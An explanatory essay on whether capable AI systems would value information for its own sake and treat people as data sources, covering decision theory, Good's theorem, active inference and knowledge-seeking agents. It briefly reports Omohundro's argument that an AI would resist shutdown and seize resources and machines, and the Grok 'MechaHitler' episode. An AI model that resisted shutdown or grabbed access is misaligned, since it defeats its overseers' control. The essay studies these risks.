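# Do intelligent systems seek information for its own sake, and how would an information-seeking AI treat people?

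## The hypothesis and the terms it depends on

Animals explore places where they have never found food, and people read about galaxies they will never visit. AI researchers have tried for decades to build learning machines that do something similar. This has led to the hypothesis that intelligent systems have a drive to acquire information, and that a very capable AI would therefore value people and other living beings, mainly as sources of data.

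The idea matters in practice because Elon Musk has made it the safety plan of his AI company, xAI. The usual worry about a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, is that it will pursue goals incompatible with humanity's survival. Much of that worry would go away if curiosity either came with intelligence or could be engineered, and if a curious AI wanted people around.

### Four claims in a chain

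An agent is anything that picks actions to bring about some result, such as an animal, a person or a program. The hypothesis consists of four claims about agents.

1. Capable agents seek information.
2. They seek it for its own sake.
3. Living beings, and people especially, are rich sources of it.
4. So a capable agent will keep living beings around, and keep them well.

Each of these can be false while the others are true. A capable agent might not look for information if it already has enough. In a reply to the forum post *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, one reader argued that AI systems that can solve their training environment without exploring will not learn to explore, and that there is so much recorded human behaviour that an AI may need to explore much less.

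An agent that seeks information may want it only as a means to some other goal, as a plumber wants to know where the pipes run in order to do a repair. An AI that wanted information for its own sake might not look for it in people. It would be choosing between people and everything else it could study or build, so it might not be enough that people are more interesting than rocks, as almost everyone agrees they are. The AI could also run out of new things to learn from people.

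Even a rich and lasting source of information can be discarded or killed by those who value it. Archives have photographed old newspapers and then thrown the paper away, and entomologists kill butterflies and pin them for their collections. The claim that an information-seeking AI would keep people is therefore separate from the claim that it would treat them well, and most of the comfort in the hypothesis comes from the second claim.

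Someone who thinks each of the four claims is 70 per cent likely, given that the ones before it are true, should think it about 24 per cent likely that all four are true. That is low for a safety plan, but disaster doesn't necessarily follow if one of the claims is false. An AI might treat people well for reasons unrelated to information, such as caring about them or following instructions.

### Who holds it and who rejects it

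Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who helped develop a type of neural network long used in speech recognition, has predicted for years that advanced AIs will be very interested in humanity, though in The Hindu's *AIs won’t really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017) he expected the interest to fade in the long run. According to the description of a podcast episode, *Jurgen Schmidhuber on Humans co-existing with AIs* (2025), he still thinks AI scientists will want to protect life. Musk presented his version of the hypothesis in a July 2023 talk, which Shin (2023) reported for Fortune in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I.* He defended it to the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 and returned to it that October in a conversation with his biographer Walter Isaacson, which Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026) translated into Chinese. Posts on internet forums,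 including *AI Needs Us?*, have also proposed the hypothesis.

The blogger Scott Alexander rejected Musk's plan within days, in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He argues that a maximally curious AI would not be safe and that no one knows how to make one. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, on the companion website to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further and argue that intelligence doesn't bring human-style curiosity with it.

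Schmidhuber's and Musk's arguments depend on slightly different claims. Schmidhuber forecasts what intelligent machines will be like, while Musk proposes how to design one. In the 2023 talk, Musk said the safest AI is one that its makers build to be "maximally curious and truth-seeking". His plan doesn't require most intelligent systems to seek information for its own sake, but it does require that engineers can build one that does.

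### Wanted for itself, or wanted for its use

Knowledge has final value for someone who wants it for itself, and instrumental value for someone who wants it for what it leads to. A child who loves dinosaurs learns the names of all the horned species with no plan to use them, so the knowledge has final value for her. When a driver checks a map to find the right exit, the knowledge has instrumental value.

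We can tell the two kinds of interest apart by removing the information's use. The driver puts down the map if a passenger says she knows the road, but the child keeps reading even after a parent tells her she will never meet a Triceratops. Decision theorists measure the driver's kind of interest by the value of information, which is how much an agent's expected result improves if it learns something before it chooses. The map's value of information is zero for a driver who already knows the way.

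The child is also picky, and may find her history homework unbearable. People are curious about some facts and not others, and the ones they ignore are often more important. So even an AI that really loved information would have to love some particular kind, and calling it "curious" doesn't specify which.

While the information is still useful, the child and the driver look much the same from outside. *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* separates three things that people often confuse: curiosity that we enjoy and value for its own sake, curiosity as a drive that evolution gave us, and the behaviours of noticing a surprise and staying with it until one has an explanation. An AI that gets anything difficult done will probably need the behaviours, but the post argues that this doesn't imply the AI will care about discovery for its own sake. That seems logically right,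 though it leaves open what will actually happen. Another reader replied that they felt "quite strongly" that powerful AIs will have curiosity drives by default, because such a drive is a very effective way for a learning system to become capable.

An information-seeking AI is one for which acquiring information has final value, whether or not it has other goals. An AI that looks things up only to finish its tasks doesn't count, however much it looks up. A data source is anything an agent values only for the information it provides. According to the hypothesis, an information-seeking AI would treat people mostly as data sources.

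### Bits, entropy and information gain

The bit is the unit of information. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty: there are two outcomes, equally likely, and seeing the coin land removes that one bit. In general an outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits when it happens, so rare outcomes carry more than common ones. Entropy is the average uncertainty about an outcome, and to get it one weights each outcome's bits by its probability and adds them up:

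H = Σ p · log₂(1/p)

For the fair coin this comes to ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1 bit. A coin with heads on both sides has an entropy of zero. The entropy of a fair die is log₂6, or about 2.58 bits. If a die is loaded so that six comes up half the time and each of the other faces one time in ten, a six carries 1 bit and any other face about 3.32 bits, which gives an average of ½ × 1 + ½ × 3.32 = 2.16 bits. The loaded die is easier to predict than the fair one, and its entropy is lower.

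Information gain, by contrast, is how much an observation is expected to reduce an agent's uncertainty about how the world works. Suppose a woman draws a die from a box that holds the fair die and the loaded one, without knowing which she has drawn. She starts with one bit of uncertainty about which die it is, and she rolls it once. If it shows a six, the probability that it is the loaded die rises from 50 to 75 per cent, and 0.81 bits of uncertainty remain. If it shows anything else, the probability drops to 37.5 per cent, and 0.95 bits remain. Sixes come up a third of the time, so the roll leaves her with about 0.91 bits on average. Its information gain is therefore about 0.09 bits.

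Before the roll, she had almost 2.5 bits of uncertainty about which face would come up, but she learned very little about her die from the result. After a hundred rolls, she will be almost sure which die she has. Each later roll will still have more than two bits of entropy, but she will learn almost nothing about the die from it.

The claim that people are rich sources of information has the same ambiguity. It can mean that people are hard to predict, or that there is a great deal left to learn about how they work. *AI Needs Us?* relies mainly on the first meaning. An agent that wanted information gain would need the second to be true, and to remain true as it learned more.

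### Four goals under one word

Even with the measures fixed, an agent that "wants information" could want at least four different things.

An information-seeking AI could want to acquire as much data as possible. A camera pointed at an untuned television would serve this goal, since every frame of static is new and the supply never ends. Static isn't knowledge, but an AI that only wanted to collect observations would have no reason to value it less than footage of a street full of people, and the static may contain more bits.

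An agent that wants to reduce its uncertainty would switch the television off, but it can also take a shortcut. It could become more certain about a die's next result by studying the die, or by gluing it to the table with the six facing up. A designer can remove the incentive to use glue by rewarding only information gain, since the agent learns nothing about how dice behave from a die stuck to the table. But then the agent has no further interest in a die it already understands.

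Finding regularities is a third goal. The first million digits of pi look as patternless as a million rolls of a die, yet a short computer program can print all of them, while the rolls almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list. Computer scientists call the length of the shortest program that produces some data its Kolmogorov complexity. An agent that looks for regularities would find pi rewarding and soon give up on the die, because it seeks data that looks complicated but has a simple structure that it can discover for itself. Some designers of curious machines reward compression progress, the number of bits an agent saves in describing its past observations after it finds a new regularity in them. In BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Schmidhuber similarly describes a curious agent as one that should learn something new about how the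 world works from its experiments.

Or the agent could want to preserve information that already exists. A conservator looks after a manuscript that nobody has opened for a century and that she may never read herself. She learns nothing by it. This is the only one of the four goals that counts against destroying a thing simply because the thing holds information. With the other three, the agent has a reason to spare something only while it still expects to get something out of it. (A goal of preservation may be content with a good copy, which is a problem if one is the original.)

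People who argue for the hypothesis switch between these goals without saying so. Musk asks for a maximally curious AI, and curiosity is about getting or understanding something new. When Patel pressed him on why such an AI would not prefer robots to people, he answered that an AI that eliminated humanity would "lose the information associated with humanity". This reason depends on the AI wanting to preserve information, and a curious AI could easily not care about that. He added that the AI would no longer see how humanity might evolve, which is a reason based on curiosity.

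### What it means for an AI to have a goal

In this debate, an AI has a goal if it pushes towards some result from many different starting points and tries another route when one is blocked. It doesn't have to feel anything. The chess program Stockfish pursues checkmate in this sense, and *If Anyone Builds It* notes that it beats the best human players without ever being happy or sad. Programmers told Stockfish what counts as winning, but nobody writes goals into a modern AI model that way. In reinforcement learning, the method Alexander has in mind, developers set the model tasks, reward some of its behaviour, and let an automatic procedure adjust the model's internal numbers to make the rewarded behaviour more likely. Rewards act on behaviour, and many different goals can lead to the same behaviour in training. Alexander imagines an AI that is rewarded for every curious-looking act and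 ends up passing every test of curiosity its makers can think of. They still would not know which of several goals they had produced, and the differences might show only once the AI had the power to act on them.

Musk's company, xAI, has already had trouble steering its AI. Yudkowsky and Soares recount in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* (If Anyone Builds It) that in 2025 xAI instructed its chatbot, Grok, not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and Grok started calling itself "MechaHitler". An instruction is more superficial than a goal, so the episode is weak evidence about what Grok wanted, if it wanted anything.

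The hypothesis is also more plausible if training steers a model's goals only loosely. If gathering information repeatedly helps a model succeed in training, the model might come to want information for its own sake without anyone having planned that. Yudkowsky and Soares think a model is more likely to simply calculate that information is useful, but they allow that language models may pick up some instrumental strategies as final values, "just like humans did".

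### What could count as evidence

Decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, can show whether information helps with almost any goal. If it does, there is good reason to expect capable agents to seek information, but no reason yet to think they want it for its own sake. Testing that requires removing the information's use, as with the driver and the child. Experimenters can do this by testing whether animals and people will give up food or money for facts they can't use. The corresponding test for a current language model is whether it works to find out things its task doesn't require. Researchers have also built machines with a curiosity reward, which gives a learning system reward for encountering or learning something new, separately from success at any task. Those machines provide evidence on whether engineers can make an AI seek information it has no further use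 for, and on which of the four goals they get when they try.

There is no direct evidence of how an information-seeking AI would treat people, because nobody has yet built one and given it power over anyone. Mathematicians have described knowledge-seeking agents, whose only goal is to learn about their environment, and we can work out in principle what such an agent would do. Beyond that, we have only arguments and the record of how curious humans have treated other species over thousands of years of having power over them. The comparison is imperfect because humans have had many reasons besides curiosity to harm or spare animals.

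## Decision theory: why information is useful for almost any goal

An agent has to choose between a gamble that pays 100 or 0 with equal chance and a safe option that pays 60. The gamble is worth 50 on average, so the agent takes the 60. Now suppose someone offers to tell the agent beforehand how the gamble will turn out. Half the time the news will be good, and the agent will gamble and get 100. The other half it will be bad, and the agent will take the 60. With the tip, the agent can expect ½ × 100 + ½ × 60 = 80 instead of 60. The value of information here is therefore 20, and the agent should be willing to pay anything less than that for the tip.

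If the safe option pays 100 instead, the same tip is worth nothing, because the gamble can never beat 100 and the agent takes the safe option regardless of the tip. The tip removes one bit of uncertainty in both cases, but it can change the agent's choice only in the first. The tip would be worth the most, 25, if the safe option paid 50, because the agent would then be indifferent between the two options without it.

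Tips are often wrong. Suppose the safe option pays 60 again and the tipster is right 80 per cent of the time. The gamble is worth 80 after good news and 20 after bad news, so the agent follows the tip and expects ½ × 80 + ½ × 60 = 70, which makes the tip worth 10. A tip from someone who is right 60 per cent of the time is worth nothing, because even after good news the gamble is worth only 60, which the agent can have for certain.

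| How often the tip is right | Uncertainty it removes | Its value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 bits | 0 |
| 60% | 0.03 bits | 0 |
| 80% | 0.28 bits | 10 |
| 90% | 0.53 bits | 15 |
| 100% | 1 bit | 20 |

An agent that wanted information gain for its own sake would pay something for the 60 per cent tip, unlike an agent that only wants the payoff.

The same calculation works for any observation. The agent finds the best option after each possible result, averages the values of those options, and subtracts the value of the option that is best without the observation. The payoffs can measure anything the agent cares about, not just money. Decision theorists call this measure utility.

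### Why free information never hurts an ideal agent

The British statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that the result of this calculation is never negative. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) explains that Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Someone who wants to bet on a horse called Eclipse can work out its chances from the fact that the champion jockey will ride it, or from that fact plus everything else she knows. Ayer's puzzle is why she should bet using the second probability, when each is correct relative to its evidence.

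Good proved that an ideal Bayesian agent does at least as well on average when it uses more evidence, as long as the evidence is free. Such an agent holds its beliefs as probabilities, revises them by the rules of probability when it learns something, and always picks the option with the highest expected utility.

The first gamble shows how the proof works. Each cell below is a payoff multiplied by the chance of the news at the top of its column.

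| | Good news | Bad news | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Safe option | 30 | 30 | 60 |

Without the tip, the agent has to choose a whole row, and the better row adds up to 60. With the tip, it can choose the better cell in each column, which gives 50 + 30 = 80. Choosing column by column can't do worse than choosing a row, because the agent could always take all its cells from the best row anyway. If f(j,k) is the cell for option j and observation k, this comes to:

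Σₖ maxⱼ f(j,k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j,k)

The two sides are equal only if the same option is best, or ties for best, whatever the agent observes. Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* compares the agent to a government that wants to raise total income. The government can impose one tax regime on the whole United States or pick the best regime for each state, and picking state by state can't produce a lower total.

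Others had found the result before Good. Frank Ramsey proved a version of it in a note that the philosopher Brian Skyrms found in a Cambridge archive in 1986. The note was published as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990). Janina Hosiasson, a Warsaw logician, published a closely related argument in 1931.

The proof holds whatever the agent wants, whether that is profits, cured patients or a complete set of stamps. This is strong support for the claim that capable agents seek information, but not for the claim that they seek it for its own sake, because Good's agent, like the driver with the map, is indifferent to any fact that can't improve a choice.

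### When it is better not to know

Good's theorem covers only free information, which is rare. Ahmed and Salow point out that information is free only if getting it takes no money or time and doesn't mean missing other opportunities. A tip worth 20 is not worth buying for 25. Someone filing a tax return could show it to every accountant in town, and each might find something, but at some point she should just send it off. An AI also needs at least computing power and time to get information. So we should expect a capable agent to leave many facts uninvestigated, including some that would have been slightly useful.

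Sometimes the knowledge itself makes a person worse off. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography can find out who the villain is before she decides. That would spoil the novel, so she would rather choose without knowing. In another case from the same post, a psychologist predicts which of two boxes you would pick without any hints and puts a dollar in that one. A friend who has seen the boxes offers you a note that names the right one, and you are 90 per cent sure the note is correct. You can expect a dollar if you ignore the note, but only 90 cents if you read it, because you will then follow it.

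Information can also hurt an agent whose opponents know the agent has it. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) uses the example of two manufacturers of the same product. Suppose production costs nothing and the price is 120 minus the total number of units they make. If both firms decide at the same time, each makes 40 units and earns 1,600. If the second firm instead sees the first firm's output before deciding, the first firm can make 60 units, knowing that the second will cut back to 30. The first firm's profit rises to 1,800 and the second firm's falls to 900. The second firm would have earned more if it couldn't see the first firm's output and the first firm knew that.

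Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, objects that this compares two different games. He argues that both situations have to be part of one larger game, in which a player who alone gets better information is never worse off. On that view, the second firm loses because its rival knows it looked, and looking in secret would not have hurt it. But in practice a firm often can't get the information without its rivals finding out. Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (1997), in *'I Don't Want to Know !'*, show that new information can have almost any effect when agents interact. It can help everyone, help only the player who didn't receive it, or hurt both sides.

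The theorem can also fail for agents that don't maximise expected utility, and many people don't. Ahmed and Salow describe a lottery that draws a number from 1 to 100. One option pays 5 million on the numbers 2 to 11, and the other pays 1 million on the numbers 1 to 11. Most people take the first. But if both options also pay 1 million on the numbers 12 to 100, the second becomes a certain million, and most people switch to it.

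An expected-utility maximiser would not switch, because both options have improved by the same amount. Someone who does switch may have a reason to refuse free information. Suppose that before she chooses, she can find out whether the number is above 11. If it is, her two options pay the same. If it isn't, she can't win the added prize, so she faces the same choice in both lotteries. In at least one of them, then, finding out can lead her to take the option she now rejects, with no offsetting benefit. Philosophers disagree about whether preferences like hers are irrational.

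Ahmed and Salow also describe a stranger case, in which blurry eyesight causes the trouble. An unmarked clock has a single hand that points in one of 60 directions, and an observer can only tell its position to within one step. If it points to 53, she learns that it points to 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so she bets on even and loses. The same thing happens wherever the hand is, so she should bet without looking or not bet at all. This relies on the contested assumption that she can't tell exactly what her evidence is. If she could, she could work out that the hand must be in the middle of the range.

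Apart from the time and resources it takes to get information, these exceptions are fairly unusual. They show that an agent doesn't have to want every freely available fact, but they barely weaken the claim that information is useful for most goals in most situations.

### From useful information to AI that wants it

Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, was one of the first to argue that advanced AI systems would share certain means even if their goals were very different. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) calls these means "drives", tendencies that a system will have unless its designers counteract them. The version published the next year (Omohundro, 2008) uses the example of a robot built to play chess. He argues that, without special precautions, the robot will resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and try to acquire resources without regard for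 anyone's safety.

Omohundro says surprisingly little about information in his lists of basic AI drives, which don't include a drive for knowledge. He does include a drive for systems to model their own operation, which goes with their drive to improve themselves. *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007) lists four drives: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. An AI would have to learn about its surroundings to do well at any of these, but the learning would serve drives that are themselves means to its goals.

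The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued more explicitly in a 2012 paper that some instrumental values would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. One of these is improving the agent's own thinking, and he said agents would tend to want many kinds of information for similar reasons. He also noted that an agent may prefer to know less if knowing more takes a lot of resources. His example was the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a good rock, attaches itself for life and then digests part of its own brain.

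Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, points out that Bostrom's thesis combines the claim that certain things would help with many goals and the claim that many agents will pursue those things. Thorstad would find money useful, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Similarly, an AI might find it useful to read everyone's medical records but choose not to if its other values weighed against doing so.

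Thorstad also reports a result by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow. If we assume little about who designs the agents, we can expect many agents to pursue only a few things: keeping their options open, keeping their current goals, and leaving less of the future to chance. Information isn't on the list, although an agent that wants to leave less to chance will often have to find things out. The case for information is still stronger than the case for money or power, because Good's theorem holds for every utility function an ideal agent could have. But the theorem is only about free information, so it doesn't cover an AI that takes over a laboratory to run its experiments.

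In *Agent Incentives* (2021), Everitt, Carey and colleagues give a test for which facts a particular agent will want. They draw the agent's situation as a diagram, with arrows from causes to effects, and mark the agent's decision and the result it cares about. Then they add an arrow from a fact to the decision, as if the agent could see that fact. The fact has value if seeing it raises the best expected result the agent can achieve. An earlier paper, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), calls this an "observation incentive".

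Everitt and colleagues prove that the shape of the diagram alone can show that many facts have no value to the agent. A fact can have value only if it is still connected to the result after we account for everything else the agent sees and the decision it makes. Their example is a system that predicts university applicants' grades. In the imagined population, the school a student attended affects the grade and gender doesn't, so the system has a reason to look at the school but not at gender. Race affects the grade only through which school a student attends. A system that already sees the school therefore gains nothing by also seeing race, but race becomes useful if the designers hide the school.

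The test applies to single decisions and to facts that the decision doesn't influence. It shows where there can be an incentive, but not how strong it is. It also shows that an instrumental interest in information is selective. An AI that wants to cure a disease has a reason to learn about a patient's blood, but no reason to learn about her childhood unless it could learn something there about the disease that it couldn't learn from her blood. It can also lose interest in one source because it has found another.

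### Doing the work of curiosity by calculation

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, that an intelligent system doesn't have to be curious, even though information is so useful. It could estimate the value of information and act on the estimate without delighting in discovery. They think people who expect an AI to be curious overlook this possibility and see only two others: a mind that delights in discovery and a mind that never bothers to learn anything.

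Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a mind could learn when to investigate without being curious, even though nobody can calculate the value of a discovery they don't yet know about. A curious person might poke at an odd patch of dirt for no reason and find buried treasure, but they say our sense of which things are worth investigating comes from experience, in this case the experience of evolution. A different mind could study the cases in which idle investigation led to something useful and adopt a policy, such as always looking into strange squawking noises in the bathroom but looking into discoloured dirt only when that takes little effort. It could also improve the policy much faster than evolution can. They add that human curiosity isn't very well tuned anyway, since people enjoy stories about Thor throwing lightning bolts and get bored by the mathematics that explains lightning.

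They also argue that an AI without curiosity would have no reason to give itself any. They imagine an AI that wants to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes. If it made itself enjoy something else, it would spend some resources on that enjoyment and make fewer cubes, so the change would be a mistake by its present standards. They compare this to a person taking a drug that makes her love opening car doors, when she already opens them whenever she needs to get into a car.

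This kind of interest can also end. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a superintelligence that wants to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake. It might spend a million years and a whole galaxy's resources trying every plausible recipe, then eat the best one for the rest of time. It would have explored more than any human ever has, but it would never be curious about cheesecake again. If an AI's interest in people were like this, it would last only as long as people had something useful to teach it.

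This argument seems right about what intelligence requires. A single possible intelligent agent that doesn't value knowledge for its own sake is enough to show that intelligence doesn't require valuing it that way, and the agent in Good's proof is an example. But the argument doesn't settle what AI developers will actually get. Yudkowsky and Soares are more confident that a superintelligence won't have humanlike curiosity than that it will rely on calculation. They allow that language models may come to value useful strategies for their own sake, and they add in a footnote that an AI rewarded early on for exploring at random might develop its own instincts and desires about information.

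This concession may be bigger than it sounds. For each thing the agent could look at, the full calculation has to cover every answer the agent might get and what it would do next in each case, including what it might look at after that. Outside of toy problems, this takes too much computation for any real agent, so real agents need shortcuts. Wanting to know things is one shortcut, and evolution seems to have produced it. Another is a learned policy of checking certain kinds of surprises, which doesn't require valuing information for its own sake. Training could produce either, or some mixture.

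If a drive for information made a system much worse at its tasks, training would tend to remove it. *Information-Seeking Decision Strategies Mitigate Risk in Dynamic, Uncertain Environments* (Barendregt, Gold and colleagues, 2025) compares two strategies for a simulated forager. One maximises food, and the other minimises uncertainty about which of two patches is more likely to yield food. The better patch could change between rounds, and on each round the forager could spend time on another noisy observation or commit to a patch. The information-seeking strategy got slightly less food on average, but its results were steadier.

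So training on results alone might do little to remove a drive to seek information. But the experiment favored the information seeker, because it could be curious only about where the food was. A drive to learn about everything might have led it to starve. Barendregt and colleagues also computed both strategies by working backwards from the last time step, so their experiment doesn't show that acting on a drive takes less computation than calculating what to do.

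Yudkowsky and Soares also reply that an AI that starts out with a curiosity drive might well replace it with a more efficient calculation. This is plausible if the AI regards the drive as a tool. But if knowledge is one of its final values, their own story about titanium cubes suggests that it would keep the drive. The AI would foresee that without its curiosity it would learn less, which would be a loss by its present standards. It would have the same reason to keep its curiosity as the AI in the story has to keep making cubes. Their argument therefore gives little reason to expect that an AI that already has curiosity as a final value would lose it. It leaves open whether training will produce such an AI.

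### Active inference: agents with curiosity built in

In one well-known theory, active inference, every agent does have an interest in information for its own sake. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues developed it as a general account of perception and action in living things. They hold that organisms perceive by adjusting their beliefs to fit what they sense, and act to bring about the sensations they expect or prefer. Both processes reduce free energy, which is roughly a measure of how badly an agent's model of the world fits its observations.

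For choices about the future, the theory uses expected free energy. Friston, Rigoli and colleagues explained it in *Active inference and epistemic value* (2015). In its most common form, the expected free energy of a plan π has two parts:

G(π) = −E[ln P(o | C)] − E[D(Q(s | o, π) ‖ Q(s | π))]

Here E is an average over what the agent predicts will happen if it follows the plan, o is the observations it would make, and s is the hidden state of the world. P(o | C) represents the agent's preferences as probabilities, with higher probabilities for observations it wants more. The first part is therefore low when the agent expects to see what it wants. In the second part, Q(s | π) is what the agent would believe about the world before the observation, and Q(s | o, π) is what it would believe afterwards. D measures how far apart those beliefs are, so its average is the information gain. The agent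 picks the plan with the lowest G, and a plan can have a low G because it leads to what the agent wants or because it gives the agent information.

The difference from Good's agent shows up in the case where the safe option pays 100. Good's agent won't give anything for the tip. An active inference agent will, because the tip still reduces its uncertainty about the gamble. The formula uses natural logarithms, so one bit counts as about 0.69 units, and the agent will give up that much of what it prefers in order to get it. This can be a lot or very little. If the agent's preferences make one outcome a hundred times as probable as another, the difference between them counts as 4.6 units, and one bit of information won't tempt it to accept the worse outcome. So even if the theory is correct, information might count for almost nothing beside the agent's other preferences. (An agent with no preferences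 among its observations would be left with only the second part, which makes it a close relative of the knowledge-seeking agents that mathematicians have studied.)

If active inference were true of all intelligent systems, it would establish the first two claims of the hypothesis together. Its supporters have presented the information term as following from a deeper principle, that agents minimise free energy. Beren Millidge, Alexander Tschantz and Christopher Buckley challenged this in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2021). They took the free energy that the theory uses for perception and extended it to future observations in what they argue is the natural way. The resulting quantity discourages exploration because it penalises observations that would change the agent's beliefs. To turn it into expected free energy, one has to subtract the information gain as a separate step, so on their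 account the information term does not follow from the principle.

Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley propose another objective that keeps the information term. Under it, the agent tries to make the future it predicts match the future it desires, counting both its observations and the hidden states behind them. This may be a better foundation, but it is still one of many objectives a designer could choose. An agent that simply maximises expected utility has no information term, yet it still seeks information whenever the expected benefit outweighs the effort of getting it. Active inference shows engineers how to build agents that seek information for its own sake, but it doesn't show that an AI built or trained in some other way will do so.

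## Mathematical models of agents whose only goal is knowledge

An active inference agent with no preferences would care only about information. The computer scientist Laurent Orseau designed an agent like that in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011). He started from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a maximally intelligent agent, which learns about an unknown world and picks the actions it expects to bring the most reward. Orseau's agent doesn't need rewards, or a teacher to decide what earns them, because its only goal is to explore its world completely.

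An agent whose only goal is knowledge is the purest case of an information-seeking AI. Agents that work for rewards must keep deciding whether to use the best option they know or look for a better one. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau told Muehlhauser (2013) that a knowledge-seeking agent doesn't face this dilemma, because its goal is always to explore.

### How the agents score what they see

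A knowledge-seeking agent starts with a list of hypotheses about its world. Each hypothesis ν gives a probability for every observation that could follow every action. The weight w(ν) is the probability the agent assigns to ν being true. In the most ambitious versions, the list contains every world that a computer program could simulate, and simpler worlds start with more weight. A world whose shortest program is K bits long (its Kolmogorov complexity) starts with a weight of about 2^(−K), so each extra bit halves the weight.

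To predict what it will see after an action, the agent averages the predictions of all its hypotheses by weight:

ξ(e) = Σ w(ν) · ν(e)

Here e is a possible observation, ν(e) is the probability that hypothesis ν gives it, and ξ(e) is the agent's overall probability for it. The sum runs over all the hypotheses. After the agent sees e, it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by ν(e)/ξ(e), so hypotheses that gave e a higher probability than the agent did gain weight.

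Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, use this notation to compare two kinds of knowledge-seeking agent. The entropy-seeking agent, which comes from Orseau's 2011 paper, values an observation by how improbable it was:

u(e) = −log₂ ξ(e)

Here u is the utility, which equals the number of bits the observation carries. An action's expected utility is the entropy of the observation that follows, so the agent prefers actions whose results it can't predict.

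Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, introduced the information-seeking agent. It values an observation by how much the observation reduces its uncertainty about which hypothesis is true:

u(e) = H(w) − H(w | e)

H(w) is the entropy of the weights before the observation, and H(w | e) is their entropy afterwards. A single surprising observation can leave the agent less certain than before, but the average reduction in entropy over all possible observations, called the information gain, is never negative.

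### The agent that tosses a coin forever

Suppose the agent has two hypotheses about its world, A and B, and gives each a weight of one half. It can press one of two buttons. The test button turns on a green light if A is true and a red light if B is true. The coin button tosses a fair coin whichever hypothesis is true.

The first time the agent considers the test button, it gives green a probability of ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½, so the colour of the light has 1 bit of entropy. The agent learns from the colour which hypothesis is true, so its uncertainty drops from 1 bit to zero, an information gain of 1 bit. For the coin, the agent gives heads a probability of ½ × ½ + ½ × ½ = ½, so the result also has 1 bit of entropy. But both hypotheses give heads the same probability, so the weights stay at one half and the agent gains no information about which hypothesis is true.

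| Action | Entropy of the result | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Test button, first press | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Test button, any later press | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Coin button, every press | 1 bit | 0 bits |

At first, the entropy-seeking agent is indifferent between the buttons. Once it has run the test, only the coin still has value to it, so it tosses the coin forever. If the coin button rolled a fair die instead, each roll would be worth 2.58 bits, and the agent would roll the die forever and never find out whether A or B is true.

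The information-seeking agent runs the test and gets its 1 bit. After that, every action has zero value to it, including tossing the coin.

Orseau told Muehlhauser that his 2011 agent might stare at a detuned television forever and that the new agent would not. The 2011 agent does work in deterministic worlds, where chance plays no part, because anything it can't predict there must depend on something it doesn't yet know about the world. Trained systems with a curiosity reward can also get stuck on noise.

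Whether an observation counts as knowledge or noise depends partly on the agent's hypotheses. Suppose the agent believed that a hidden program had fixed all the coin's results in advance, and it considered every sequence equally likely. Each toss would then rule out half the remaining sequences, so even the information-seeking agent would have a reason to keep tossing. Likewise, it would care what someone has for lunch if it saw the choice as a clue to something it could learn, but not if it saw the choice as chance.

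Aslanides and colleagues tested simplified versions of both kinds of agent in small simulated mazes, most of them ten squares by ten. One square held a dispenser that paid out 75 per cent of the time. In some runs, the agents knew the layout of the maze but not where the dispenser was. Once they found it, its payouts were the only thing they couldn't predict, so the entropy-seeking agents stayed there. The information-seeking agent had nothing left to learn, so it wandered at random.

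In other runs, the agents didn't know the layout either, and the information-seeking agent explored considerably more of the maze than the others. In one of these runs, it came across the dispenser early but ignored it, and by step 440 it had discovered more than 90 per cent of the maze.

### The limit on how much an agent can learn

The agent with two hypotheses ran out of things to learn after one observation. The same will happen eventually to any information-seeking agent that can settle all its uncertainty, if it starts with a finite amount. Write H₀ for the entropy of its starting beliefs, H₁ for their entropy after one observation, and so on. Each observation is worth the drop in entropy it causes, so after T observations the total is:

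(H₀ − H₁) + (H₁ − H₂) + … + (H_{T−1} − H_T) = H₀ − H_T

The middle terms cancel. Entropy can't be negative, so neither the total nor its expected value can exceed H₀, whatever the agent does and however long it runs.

An agent with 1,024 equally likely hypotheses starts with log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of uncertainty. Ten yes-or-no tests that each halve the remaining hypotheses will give it all 10 bits, and after that no experiment has any value to it. Doubling the number of hypotheses adds only one bit. In practice, an agent may still take a long time to run out of things to learn. If it started with a billion billion bits of uncertainty and learned a billion bits a second, it would take almost 32 years.

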